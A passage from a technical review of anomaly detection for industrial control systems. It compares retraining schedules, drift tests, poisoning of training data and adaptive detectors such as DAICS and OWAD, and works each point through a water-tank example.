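Writing disturbances into recorded data also leaves out the process's reaction. When an intruder raises a real setpoint, the controller reacts and the process follows. In Blakely's data, only the setpoint changes. For the 500 mm tank, the setpoint would be 515 mm while the level stayed at 500, a mismatch that a working controller would soon correct. The perfect classical score on setpoint changes that mimic an operator could depend partly on mismatches like this. Blakely doesn't know whether the missing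 reaction makes detection easier or harder. He could have avoided the problem on the simulator by running it with the controllers responding, but he didn't.

Of the 2,796 segments in the plant data, 96.4% were steady running and none were startups or shutdowns. Hartung and colleagues removed startups and shutdowns from their data. Blakely expects neural networks to do better than classical detectors at plants that often change modes, but neither study tests this.

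The two studies disagree about which kind of detector is better. Hartung and colleagues report that the best neural method beat the best simple one on all three plant datasets by F1-score, while Blakely's best classical detectors beat the neural ones. In each study the winning group was also the larger one, which gave it more chances to produce the top score. Hartung and colleagues tested 26 neural methods against 4 simple ones, and Blakely tested 4 classical detectors against 2 neural ones. Group averages are less affected by group size, and in the distillation benchmark the simple methods' average F1-score of 0.548 fell within the neural groups' range of 0.482 to 0.564. This evidence therefore gives a plant owner little reason to choose either kind without a trial on local data.

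Blakely's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and he discloses that generative AI helped write the text and analysis code, which he then checked. His comparison also can't separate the effect of simulation from the other differences between a chemical process and a sodium loop. Even so, Hartung and colleagues also found that simulator results overstate performance on a real plant, and they used different equipment, faults and scores. The size of the gap is much less certain, since it ranged from no loss of performance to an almost total loss, depending on the detector and the disturbance.

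Blind spots that follow from the scoring rule are also likely to appear at other plants, because they don't depend on the process. A plant owner can check for them before buying a detector by adding a constant to one sensor's recorded readings and seeing whether the score changes. This check can't show how the detector's performance changes over time, which has to be tested on readings recorded after the training period.

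## Trials of retraining: when to retrain and on which data

Maintainers can update a stale model by retraining it, which means fitting it again in full on newer data. Scheduled retraining happens every day, week or month, whether or not anything has changed. Triggered retraining happens only when a drift test, a program that compares recent data with older data, finds a difference above some limit. Maintainers must also choose whether to train on the full history, which grows with every new reading, or on a sliding window of only the most recent readings.

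A plant can combine these options. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a factory system that runs weekly and retrains a model if its performance has dropped, staff have replaced or serviced equipment, or enough new data have come in.

### A comparison on computer-operations data

In *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2024) compared options for when to retrain anomaly detectors and which data to use. They used 67 series of hourly internet traffic from Yahoo, each one to two months long, and 17 series of measurements from Amazon's cloud servers, such as processor load, taken every five minutes for 5 to 17 days. They trained each detector on the first half of a series and tested it on the second half, retraining weekly for the Yahoo data and daily for the server data.

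Of the five detectors, two had F1-scores below 0.1, so the team dropped them. A third, SR-CNN, scored 0.82 on the server data when it received the whole second half at once, but only 0.05 when it received one day at a time. The most useful results come from the other two: an LSTM autoencoder, which is a reconstruction network for sequences, and the spectral residual method, which looks for anomalies after converting the series into frequencies. Their F1-scores were:

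| Detector and data | Never retrained | Full history | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder, Yahoo | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| LSTM autoencoder, servers | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Spectral residual, Yahoo | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Retraining helped the autoencoder, and it helped more with recent data than with the full history. The spectral residual method got worse with a sliding window, possibly because a shorter series contains less information about frequencies.

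Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues triggered retraining with a drift test called FEDD. It calculates eight features of a stretch of data, such as its variance and the correlation between neighbouring readings, and compares them with those of a reference stretch. With a sliding window, the autoencoder scored 0.41 on Yahoo with triggered retraining and 0.46 with scheduled retraining. On the servers, the scores were 0.36 and 0.37 respectively. Precision was almost the same under both policies, but the autoencoder found fewer anomalies with triggered retraining. The researchers suspect that FEDD missed some of the changes.

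Part of the benefit of retraining may have come from resetting the threshold. The team set the autoencoder's threshold at the largest error on its training data, so each retraining also recalculated the threshold. A plant might get some of the same improvement by recalculating the threshold without retraining the model.

These results may not transfer to plants. Each detector monitored a single series, whereas a plant has many linked variables and controllers that compensate for faults. None of the series lasted longer than about two months, so the trials could not test whether it helps to keep data from last winter or an annual shutdown. This favours the sliding window, because it discards older data. The team also assumed that the anomalies in the training data were known and removed them before fitting the autoencoder, but a plant owner who retrains on last week's readings has no such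 labels.

### Schedules and drift tests

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, also found that schedules usually did better, in a larger experiment with 3,933 runs. He used labelled classifiers on synthetic data, network traffic and loan records. In the synthetic test, the data changed halfway through 10,000 records, and each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. For models that stayed fixed between retrainings, the average accuracy after the change was:

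| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Alternating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Triggered by a rising error rate | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Triggered by the drift test ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrained | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error-rate trigger often used up its retrainings in response to noise before the data had changed. ADWIN, which compares the average error in two parts of a recent window, rarely detected gradual change. Triggers did better when conditions alternated, but the difference could be due to chance.

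The cap on retrainings explains some of the schedule's advantage, and a plant that could retrain at any time wouldn't face that cap. ADWIN's trouble with gradual change is more relevant to plants, where pumps wear and sensors drift slowly. However, both triggers needed the correct label immediately after each prediction, which a detector of rare attacks can't get. Dasari also considered wind-farm and pump data but rejected both. The pump task was so easy that accuracy stayed above 99.9% even after he introduced drift.

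Triggers did better in other trials. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compared monthly retraining with FEDD-triggered retraining for forecasts of computer capacity. The trigger gave more accurate forecasts for half of the series and needed fewer retrainings, but it did worse on most of the series from one machine. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025), one drift test never fired on one dataset, so the model did no better than one that was never retrained. On another dataset, two tests fired so often that they used more energy than retraining on a schedule. Yet on all three datasets, at least one test saved energy without reducing accuracy, so the choice of drift test seems to matter a lot.

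One common drift test is the population stability index (PSI), which the factory system uses along with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It divides the range of readings into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the share of old readings in bin i and pᵢ is the share of new ones. Suppose the readings from the 500 mm tank fall into three bins, each with a third of the old data. After the setpoint rises to 515 mm, the shares are 2.7%, 11.6% and 85.7%, and the PSI is 1.5.

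PSI is unreliable for small samples. With ten bins, n independent new readings and a long reference record, PSI averages about 9/n even if nothing has changed. That is 0.18 for 50 readings and 0.045 for 200. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which tested five drift tests on income data, found that PSI often raised false alarms with fewer than about 200 samples. In a plant, correlation between readings makes the problem worse. If the correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.8, the tank's 1,440 readings a day are equivalent to only about 160 independent ones.

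Triggers have a further disadvantage in security, because an attack also makes new data differ from old data and can set off retraining just as attack readings enter the training set. Scheduled retraining takes in attack data only if it happens to coincide with an attack. Neither Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues nor Dasari tested this.

### Five years of batches from a chemical manufacturer

Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison on process data in *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*. They used five years of records on about 1,200 batches of a chemical that their employer, the Merck Group, makes for the semiconductor industry. During that period, a supplier moved production of one raw material to another site. The team used a random forest to predict a quality measurement of the finished product, and retrained it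 every 5 batches (about every ten days), every 100 batches (about every seven months) or never.

Retraining every 5 batches worked best, while retraining every 100 was only slightly better than never retraining. The size of the benefit is unclear. Gao and colleagues report about 80% fewer out-of-range predictions in one comparison, but in their main benchmark, predictions in the worst category fell by only 25–30% after sudden changes and 10–15% under gradual drift.

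Gao and colleagues also compared training on a fixed window of 100 batches with training on a growing history. With frequent retraining, the two performed about equally well. Under gradual drift, the growing history gave steadier results, and models rarely retrained on the fixed window sometimes made more bad predictions than a model that was never retrained. They expect a growing history to suit recurring patterns, such as seasons or filter replacements, and a fixed window to suit permanent changes, such as a new supplier.

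They didn't test triggered retraining. They argue that a trigger acts only after predictions have become poor, and that it could hardly improve on such frequent retraining. The first point applies to triggers based on prediction errors, but a trigger based on the raw-material data could fire when the first batches from a new site arrive. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) supports using triggers when predicting the quality of sintered ore. Its model made clearly larger errors without its response to detected drift, but this model was updated by fine-tuning, not full retraining.

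Quality prediction is easier to maintain than attack detection because measurements of the finished product later show whether each prediction was right. No published trial appears to compare scheduled and triggered retraining for an attack detector on data from a working plant. For models that estimate process variables, *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests retraining daily or weekly for slow drift, and also when a drift measure stays above its limit for several windows in a row.

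### What a 30-day window costs

Suppose the maintainers of the 500 mm tank refit its control chart every night on the last 30 days of readings. Someone raises the setpoint to 515 mm. After d days, a share f = d/30 of the window comes from the new setpoint. The readings in the window have a mean of 500 + 15f mm and a variance of 100 + 225f(1 − f), which gives these three-sigma limits:

| Days since the change | Alarm band | False alarms a day | Readings that raise an alarm if an attack lowers the level to 485 mm |
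|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 470 to 530 mm | 96 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 468 to 537 mm | 21 | 4.6% |
| 10 | 468 to 542 mm | 5 | 4.7% |
| 15 | 470 to 545 mm | 2 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 473 to 547 mm | 1 | 12% |
| 25 | 478 to 547 mm | 1 | 25% |
| 30 | 485 to 545 mm | 4 | 50% |

New readings outnumber old ones in the window from day 16. By day 10, the false alarms have nearly stopped, but the detector is slightly worse at detecting the attack than on the day of the change, so the control room might wrongly think that it has recovered. It recovers fully only when the last old reading leaves the window. With a full history that already covers a year at 500 mm, the new readings would take another year to outnumber the old ones.

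Maintainers who know the date of the change can discard the older readings and recentre the band much sooner, but they still have to decide how much new data is enough. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) points out that standard drift tests don't answer this question. One day of readings at 515 mm may be enough to find the new average, but it can't show how the level behaves at weekends.

A short window also drops data from rare but legitimate operating modes. Suppose staff hold the level at 300 mm while they clean the tank for two days every May, and the detector keeps a separate band for each mode it finds in its training data. By July, the cleaning data have left the 30-day window. The following May, the detector raises an alarm on nearly every reading for two days, about 2,880 alarms in all. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) warns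 more generally that a moving window can discard useful old data.

A detector with a single band has the opposite problem. While the two days of cleaning are in its window, its limits stretch from about 334 to 639 mm, so for most of a month it misses nearly any attack on the level. Maintainers could avoid both problems by storing the cleaning data separately, adding them to each training set and fitting a separate band for that mode.

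### Retraining on contaminated data

New data can contain ordinary faults as well as attacks. In *Staying Alive* (2025), retraining reduced a model's error by about 15% on data from a refinery fractionator with a drifting flow sensor. Retraining an anomaly detector in the same way could hide the fault, because the detector would then classify the sensor's wrong readings as normal.

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, published in August 2026, measured the effect of attack data on 11 detectors trained on SWaT. The researchers contaminated the normal training data in three ways. They added randomly chosen attack readings, added the attack readings closest to the average normal reading, or added noise to some of the normal readings. The amount was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. They repeated each test with three random seeds and compared the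 average F1-scores:

| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Largest loss from contamination |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histograms | 0.771 | 0.007 |
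| Cluster-based outlier factor | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance | 0.726 | 0.126 |

Four of the five best detectors on clean data lost at least half of their F1-score when random attack readings made up 1% of the data. The nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.848 to 0.335, and the LSTM autoencoder from 0.881 to 0.440. Attack readings close to the normal average did less damage at low levels, but at 10% they severely affected some of the same detectors. Noise had little effect at the one strength tested.

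The nearest-neighbour detector scores a reading by its distance from the fifth-closest training reading, so a handful of similar attack readings in the training data can make another one look normal. PCA and histograms summarise all of the training data, so a small share of attack readings changes the summary only slightly.

The way the researchers split the data probably exaggerates the losses. For ten of the detectors, a random split put pieces of the same attack in both the contaminated training data and the test data. For the LSTM autoencoder, they also drew the added readings from across the attack period. The experiment therefore mainly shows how training on an attack hides that same attack, and the effect on detecting a different attack could be much smaller. However, the researchers made the test easier for the detectors by setting every threshold on clean validation data with labelled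 attacks, whereas a plant that retrains on contaminated data may well use the same data to set its threshold.

The choice of window also affects contamination. An unnoticed 12-hour attack makes up 1.7% of a 30-day window but only 0.14% of a year's history. The attack leaves the window after a month but stays in the full history. The smaller share should help PCA more than nearest neighbours, because a new attack reading would still resemble the few attack readings in the long history.

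If an attacker changes the data slowly, a retrained detector may come to accept the changes as normal. In *Learn to Adapt*, Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022) use an industrial control system as their example and warn that periodic retraining isn't robust to drift caused by an attacker.

### Quarantine, a frozen reference and rollback

One defence is to quarantine new data until someone has had time to discover an attack. Shi and colleagues tested an automatic version on five detectors, each applied to SWaT, WADI and HAI. They left the detectors unchanged and updated only the mean and covariance of the normal residuals every hour, using a 12-hour window that ended an hour earlier. Updates paused while alarms were unusually frequent.

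Updating in all 15 combinations raised the average AUC only slightly, from 0.751 with a frozen reference to 0.759. Shi and colleagues then divided each recording into one-hour blocks and calculated the ratio of the typical score to its expected value on normal data. Updating only where this ratio was above 10 raised the average AUC to 0.809. Updating had lowered the AUC of all eight combinations with low ratios, including a drop of 0.369 for one detector on SWaT.

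This supports keeping a reference that still fits, but a plant couldn't have used the rule in this form, because it requires the complete recording. The rule also transferred poorly to the distillation data from Straubing, where 17 recordings met its criteria for updating but updates helped in only 5 of them. The delay and pause didn't always keep attacks out of the reference either. A one-hour quarantine is useful only if someone recognises the attack within an hour. A week-long quarantine would allow more time, but new readings would then need 22 days instead of 15 to fill half of the 30-day window after the tank's setpoint change.

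Maintainers can also keep a frozen model running next to the retrained one. Suppose a level sensor drifts by 1 mm a week. Each weekly model differs from the last by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which is easy to overlook. After 30 weeks, however, the readings have moved three standard deviations from the frozen model's centre. After a legitimate setpoint change, the frozen model raises constant alarms, so someone has to approve the new data and set a new reference.

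Keeping the old model also makes rollback possible. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) describes a system for process plants that uses shift logs and maintenance records to correct a model's estimates. If the records are unclear or the signals conflict, the system reduces the correction or returns to the original model. Rolling back an anomaly detector removes what it learned from an attack, but also any legitimate changes it learned since the old version. If the maintainers have stored each version's training data, they can delete the attack period and retrain on the rest.

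An old model can also stay in use during retraining. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* instead recommends suspending anomaly decisions after a detected change until the new model is ready. This prevents false alarms, but if the change was an attack, the detector is off while the attack continues. The old model would at least detect large deviations, and a mass-balance check could keep running alongside it.

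## Trials of detectors that adapt after deployment

Adaptation changes only part of a deployed detector, such as its last layers or its alarm threshold, as new data arrive. Researchers also call it online learning when the changes are small and continuous. An adaptive detector can adjust to a process change within minutes, while the tank's detector, retrained on a 30-day window, took weeks. Faster adaptation leaves less time to check whether the change was legitimate before the detector treats it as normal.

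### Updates after a technician's verdict

A technician makes this judgement in DAICS, a detector that Abdelaty and colleagues tested on SWaT and WADI. On SWaT, its neural network takes 60 seconds of sensor readings and actuator states, skips the next 50 seconds and forecasts the sensor readings for the four seconds after that. Without the gap, the network could do well by copying the latest reading. One branch of the network memorises which readings occur together in the training data, and the other generalises to new combinations.

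The last layers split into sections, each of which forecasts a group of sensors under one controller. For a section g with m sensors, the error at time t is

e_g(t) = (1/m) Σ [ŷᵢ(t) − yᵢ(t)]²

DAICS raises an alarm if this error stays above the section's threshold for 30 seconds. For actuators, it keeps a list of every combination of states in the training data (146 for SWaT and 2,001 for WADI) and raises an alarm on any other combination.

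If the technician decides that an actuator alarm was false, DAICS adds the new combination to the list. After a false sensor alarm, it retrains only the section of the network that caused the alarm, with 100 passes over a batch of 32 one-second samples from around that time. This takes 0.4 seconds on SWaT and 0.8 seconds on WADI. Leaving the rest of the network unchanged limits the damage if those 32 seconds don't represent the plant's new behaviour well.

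The actuator list works well for a standby pump, because a technician has to judge its first run only once. But the procedure has no step for removing an entry. If a technician mistakes an intruder's combination of pumps and valves for a legitimate one, DAICS will accept that combination from then on.

Abdelaty and colleagues ran DAICS with and without these updates:

| | SWaT, with updates | SWaT, without | WADI, with updates | WADI, without |
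|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1-score | 0.889 | 0.777 | 0.804 | 0.562 |
| False alarms | 645 | 1,251 | 226 | 684 |
| Attacks detected | 33 of 36 | Not given | 14 of 15 | Not given |

The updates removed about half of the false alarms on SWaT and two thirds on WADI. The table doesn't give the number of attacks detected without updates, so it is unclear whether the updates also caused the detector to miss more attacks.

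The remaining false alarms would still keep a technician busy, at 6.6 an hour on SWaT and 5.3 an hour on WADI. The SWaT rate comes to about 158 a day, compared with the three a day that Blakely allowed each detector, though Abdelaty and colleagues think 6.6 an hour seems manageable.

They also tried showing the technician only alarms that last for a minimum time. With a five-second minimum, the false alarm rate on SWaT fell to about two an hour and DAICS still detected 33 attacks, so most of the false alarms must have lasted less than five seconds. With a 20-second minimum, the rate fell to about one an hour, but DAICS detected only 28 attacks. On WADI, precision and recall both fell even with the five-second minimum.

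These results probably overstate how well DAICS would work in a plant. The experiments used recordings, so the verdicts on alarms presumably came from the datasets' labels and were correct and immediate. A technician might need ten minutes to check an alarm, and the same cause could set off several more in that time. Abdelaty and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest F1-scores on these two datasets, then kept those settings when they switched the updates off.

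### A threshold that follows the error

DAICS has a second form of adaptation that involves no technician. A small neural network forecasts each section's error from its recent errors, after a filter has smoothed out short spikes. The threshold is

T_g = T_base + the largest forecast error

where T_base is the mean plus one standard deviation of the errors on attack-free validation data. T_base stays fixed after deployment, but the small network trains for one pass on every new batch of errors.

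Adapting the threshold helps when the plant gets noisier. Abdelaty and colleagues added artificial noise to the SWaT readings and compared DAICS with an earlier network that had a fixed threshold. The earlier network flagged most records as anomalies, and its precision fell to about 0.31 on average. DAICS performed better, although the two detectors differ in more than their thresholds.

The procedure's weakness is that it doesn't check whether the recent errors came from normal operation. If the small network only carried forward the error from 50 seconds earlier, a fault whose error grew by less than T_base every 50 seconds would never cross the threshold, however large the error became. The real network is more complicated, and whether it fails this way has not been measured.

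Two of the three SWaT attacks that DAICS missed had no noticeable effect on the plant. In the third, the attacker gradually lowered a tank's level reading to make the tank overflow. The level was already falling when the attack began, so the false readings were close to the forecast.

### Labelling a small sample

A technician who uses DAICS has to judge alarms one at a time. OWAD, Han and colleagues' method, instead compares a batch of new data with the old data, and people label only the samples that best account for the difference. It works with any neural-network detector trained on normal data and has four steps.

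OWAD first calibrates each score by converting it into a rank among the scores of known normal data. In the example of the 500 mm tank, the score is the reading's distance from 500 mm. A reading of 515 mm is 1.5 standard deviations away, and 13% of the old normal readings are at least as far away, so its calibrated score is 0.13. While the process stays the same, calibrated scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 20% of them fall below 0.2. After the setpoint rises to 515 mm, 59% of them fall below 0.2.

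**Testing for a shift.** OWAD sorts the old and new calibrated scores into bins and measures how far apart the two distributions are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P log(P / Q)

P and Q are the shares of the two sets of scores in each bin. To judge whether D is large, OWAD mixes the old and new scores, splits them at random many times and recalculates D for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D as large as the real one, it reports a shift.

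This test detected known shifts in network traffic and computer logs only when it used calibrated scores. The p-values were 0.13 and 0.06 with raw scores, and both were 0.00 to two decimal places with calibrated scores. For data that had not shifted, the p-values with calibrated scores stayed high (0.49 and 0.93). Readings from a tank would be a harder case, because both random splitting and the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value ignore the correlation between neighbouring readings.

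**Choosing what to label.** Next, OWAD tries to rebuild the new distribution from as many old samples and as few new ones as possible. It gives each sample a weight between 0 (leave out) and 1 (use), and looks for the weights that minimise

mismatch + λ₁ × labelling cost + λ₂ × indecision

The mismatch is the divergence between the new and rebuilt scores. The labelling term increases with each old sample left out and each new sample used, and the last term penalizes intermediate weights. A plant short of staff can raise λ₁ to reduce the number of samples it has to label. OWAD also selects every new sample whose score lies outside the old range.

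In an illustration with five old and five new samples, OWAD keeps three old samples and selects two new ones. People then label only those two, instead of all five new samples, and discard any anomalies.

**Updating the model.** OWAD then trains the detector on the selected samples, with a penalty for changing parameters that still matter:

L′ = L + λ₃ Σ Ωᵢ (θᵢ* − θᵢ)²

L is the detector's usual training error, θᵢ is a parameter's value before the update and θᵢ* is its value afterwards. Ωᵢ measures how strongly the parameter affects the detector's output on old samples, with more weight given to the samples OWAD kept than to those it left out. A parameter that mattered only for outdated behaviour can therefore change freely.

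The penalty is meant to stop the detector from forgetting behaviour that is still valid. It raised the F-score by only about 2% in the experiments, so most of OWAD's benefit must come from the other steps. It also may not protect a rare mode such as the tank's annual cleaning, because OWAD could leave out the old cleaning readings as outdated if the new batch has none.

### How much labelling it saves

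Han and colleagues compared OWAD with four other ways of updating a detector, including retraining on old and new samples together. They used ten years of network traffic, 214 days of supercomputer logs and 58 days of login records, but no process data.

On the supercomputer logs, each detector was updated once, with labels for at most 30% of the new samples, and tested at several later dates. At the first date, OWAD cut false alarms from 2,404 to 1,491 and missed anomalies from 135 to 120, and no other method reduced both. At the third date, the detector with OWAD had an F-score of 0.65, compared with 0.43 for ordinary retraining and 0.42 without an update.

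Labelling 5% of the new samples was enough for OWAD on the login records, and 10% was enough on the network traffic. It needed 30% on the supercomputer logs, but many entries were identical, so this came to fewer than a thousand distinct logs at the first date. With so few labels, some of the other methods did worse than no update. Some of the other methods outperformed OWAD when they had labels for nearly every sample. On the login records, ordinary retraining was sometimes slightly better than OWAD when it had dozens of times as many labels.

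Early updates also worked better than late ones. At the third date, a detector that OWAD had updated at the first date scored about 0.65 on the logs, while one updated at the second date scored below 0.45. Han and colleagues suggest that the shift grew over time and became harder to correct.

### A trial at a Chinese grid company

The same researchers tried OWAD at a large electricity transmission company in China. They used event logs from the servers and workstations of its supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, the central computers from which staff monitor and control the grid. The trial ran for 18 weeks from October 2021 and covered more than 20 devices, each with its own detector. Analysts checked the alarms to see which were false. Han and colleagues give the counts for three representative devices:

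| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update needed |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

A single update removed 91% of the false alarms on device B and 97% on device C. The samples that OWAD selected also helped the analysts find the causes. On B, the number of users and their file transfers had changed gradually. On C, a system update around week 9 had changed the order in which services started after a reboot.

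The analysts could trace much of the shift to a real event, which is better evidence than a p-value. But they also found that operators had started services and forgotten to close them. If the analysts label such logs as normal, the detector learns to accept services that operators left running by mistake, and an intruder might use one.

The trial counted only false alarms because the company had no confirmed attacks to test against, so it can't show whether the updated detectors would still catch an attack. The labelling effort is also uncertain. Han and colleagues report that an operator needed about half an hour to label some 200 logs, but this was for device A, where the test had found no shift. They give no times for B and C. The trial used event logs, not sensor readings, so it is stronger evidence for OWAD on the computers that run a grid than on the physical process.

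### Adapting without labels

In test-time adaptation, the detector updates itself without a technician, using the unlabelled data it is monitoring. A rule in the program determines which readings it may learn from. An early example is M2N2, which Kim, Park and Choo presented in 2024 in *When Model Meets New Normals*. It combines such a rule with an estimate of the data's current trend.

The 500 mm tank is enough to show what such a combination can and can't do. Replace the fixed centre of its control chart with a running average m, and let a reading x update the average only if the two are within 30 mm of each other:

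m(t) = m(t−1) + γ [x(t) − m(t−1)] if |x(t) − m(t−1)| ≤ 30 mm

Otherwise, m stays the same and the chart raises an alarm. The constant γ sets how fast the chart adapts. This chart is far simpler than M2N2 but has the same two components.

Suppose γ is 0.01 and the readings are independent. When the setpoint rises to 515 mm, the average moves halfway to the new level in about 76 minutes. The extra false alarms soon stop, without anyone having to report the change or label data.

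Now suppose a controller fault makes the level rise by 1 mm an hour. When the level rises by r mm per reading, the average settles about r/γ behind it, which is 1.7 mm here. The chart therefore raises between four and five alarms a day, compared with four in normal operation, even after 100 hours, when the level has reached 600 mm. A chart with fixed limits would be raising alarms on half of its readings by hour 30, when the level reached 530 mm.

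A smaller γ makes the chart harder to fool but slower to follow legitimate changes:

| | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cover half of a 15 mm setpoint change | 76 minutes | 13 hours |
| Fastest steady rise that the average can follow | About 9 mm an hour | About 0.9 mm an hour |

With the smaller value, the average can't keep up with a rise of 1 mm an hour. After about 30 hours, the chart raises alarms at a rate of 96 a day, and the rate keeps growing. But a fault half as fast would still go undetected, and so would an attack slow enough to stay below the limit.

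The rule can also keep the chart from adapting to a legitimate change. If the operator raises the setpoint by 60 mm at once, nearly every reading is more than 30 mm from the average and can't update it. Even with γ = 0.01, the average moves by only about half a millimetre on the first day, and the alarms continue until someone intervenes. The chart therefore adapts to changes that are slow or small but not to those that are both fast and large, whether or not they are legitimate.

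### Newer rules for choosing readings

Researchers have since looked for better ways to choose the readings a detector learns from. The title of *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (2026) suggests the same difficulty in reconstruction networks, where a detector that learns only from readings it already classifies as normal may learn too little about new ones.

*CANDI* (2026) describes a method that identifies alarms that are probably false and adapts to them. It leaves the original detector unchanged and adds a small module before it and another after it. The first adjusts incoming readings to resemble the training data, and the second adjusts the detector's reconstructions to match current normal operation. In the tank, the first module might learn to subtract 15 mm from each reading and the second to add it back. The modules can also learn changes in how variables depend on each other,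 such as when a pump starts delivering less water at the same speed.

Learning from alarms could help with the 60 mm setpoint change, which the running average could not follow. It also makes a wrong choice more serious, because some of the readings that set off alarms come from real attacks, which can look just like legitimate changes.

*When Normality Shifts* (2026) presents a method for tabular data that also aims to learn new normal patterns while keeping anomalies out of the update. The detector trains further on a whole batch of unlabelled data before giving its final results, then flags a share of the batch equal to the assumed share of anomalies. Control room operators can't wait for a complete batch before they learn of an attack, and they don't know what share of next week's readings will be anomalous. The method would suit a daily review of stored data better than live alarms.

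Shi and colleagues tested automatic hourly updates, which on average barely improved detection on process data. This result gives little reason to adapt every detector without labels.

### Suspending decisions during a change

In September 2026, Witulska and colleagues proposed a more cautious approach for machines with regular cycles. A separate program monitors the process for a change of regime, meaning a lasting change in its level, spread or settings. When the program finds one, the detector stops making anomaly decisions until it has been retrained on data from the new regime.

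They did not test this procedure, and they list event-triggered retraining as future work. They instead tested a band of acceptable values that varies over the machine's cycle. On vibration data from a gas compressor, the band rejected about 65% of the anomalies their earlier detector had flagged.

A pause would do little harm in the compressor's case. One cycle lasts about 48 milliseconds, and Witulska and colleagues recommend at least three complete cycles of training data, which the sensor collects in about a seventh of a second. Most of the pause would be computing time, since their program took about 70 seconds to train on 2,000 readings. The anomalies they wanted to find were also fairly harmless, such as electrical interference that distorts performance figures.

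A water tank whose level follows daily demand has a one-day cycle, so a three-cycle pause lasts three days. During that time the detector would not flag an overflow, a leak or an intruder at the pump controls. If the plant has 50 unreported changes a year, as in the earlier example, and no two pauses overlap, the detector would be off for 150 days.

An attacker could also trigger the pause with a modest setpoint change, then carry out the real attack while the detector was off. Data recorded during the attack could even end up in the training data for the new regime.

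Keeping the old model in use during retraining would reduce this risk. Once the new model was ready, the maintainers could also run it over the readings from the pause. This check would be too late to stop an attack in progress, but it could reveal one that ended before the new regime's training data began.

### Who decides that a change is legitimate

All of these methods can reduce false alarms after a harmless change. They differ in why the detector gets to treat the new data as normal:

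| Method | What starts an update | Why the new data count as normal |
|---|---|---|
| DAICS, forecasts and actuator list | A false alarm | A technician recognised the cause |
| DAICS, threshold | Every new batch of errors | No check |
| OWAD | A statistical test | People labelled the selected samples |
| Running average with a limit | Every reading within the limit | The reading is close to recent ones |
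| CANDI | Data selected during operation | The program judged the alarms to be false |
| Suspension and retraining | A detected change of regime | No check |

The two methods with human labels can use information that isn't in the readings. For example, a technician can phone the control room and learn that someone raised the setpoint on purpose. Abdelaty and colleagues assume that technicians can recognise false alarms caused by changes in the plant, but if nobody reported the change, the technician may have only the same readings as the detector.

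A technician who has to judge an alarm every nine minutes could easily start marking every one as false. If each attack that DAICS detected on SWaT had raised one alarm, doing so would have been right about 95% of the time, but each wrong verdict would train DAICS to treat part of an attack as normal.

OWAD needs labels in occasional batches, which leaves time to consult maintenance records but delays its response to changes. In the grid trial, the checks came nine weeks apart, so a change just after one check could have caused false alarms for two months. Han and colleagues therefore recommend extra checks after events such as system updates, but this again depends on someone reporting the update.

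Neither group tested what happens when people give the detector wrong feedback. Han and colleagues leave incorrect labels and deliberate attacks on OWAD for future work, and Abdelaty and colleagues exclude attackers who know enough about the detector to evade it. A useful trial would be to mark a few real attacks as false alarms, let the detector update, then repeat those attacks and count how many it still detects.

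## What operating sites and their staff report

A few researchers have used data from working installations instead of testbeds, as Han and colleagues did at the grid company. Others have interviewed the people who run or protect such sites.

### Network traffic from two water plants

Hadziosmanovic, Sommer and colleagues (2014), in *Through the eye of the PLC*, used network traffic from two working water treatment plants that together served about a million people. Their detector passively monitors the traffic, extracts each new value of a process variable, and fits a separate forecasting model to each variable. It doesn't need a prior description of the plant.

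Hadziosmanovic and colleagues wanted to catch attackers who change a controller's configuration. Standard intrusion detection systems miss these attacks because they don't interpret process values. Their example is Stuxnet, malware that made centrifuges spin outside their permitted range. They report that their detector can find direct attacks on process control, but they only explored whether it could also find some falsified sensor readings.

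Fung, Zeng and Bauer, in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (2024), rebuilt this kind of detector as a linear model that forecasts each variable from its own last ten values. The forecasts of such a model partly adjust when the process changes. Suppose neighbouring readings in the 500 mm tank have a correlation of 0.8 and the model forecasts each reading from the previous one. After the setpoint rises to 515 mm, the forecasts average 512 mm, so the average error is 3 mm, half the errors' normal standard deviation of 6 mm. With three-sigma limits on the error, the detector raises about 9 false alarms a day, compared with 96 for the fixed band on the level.

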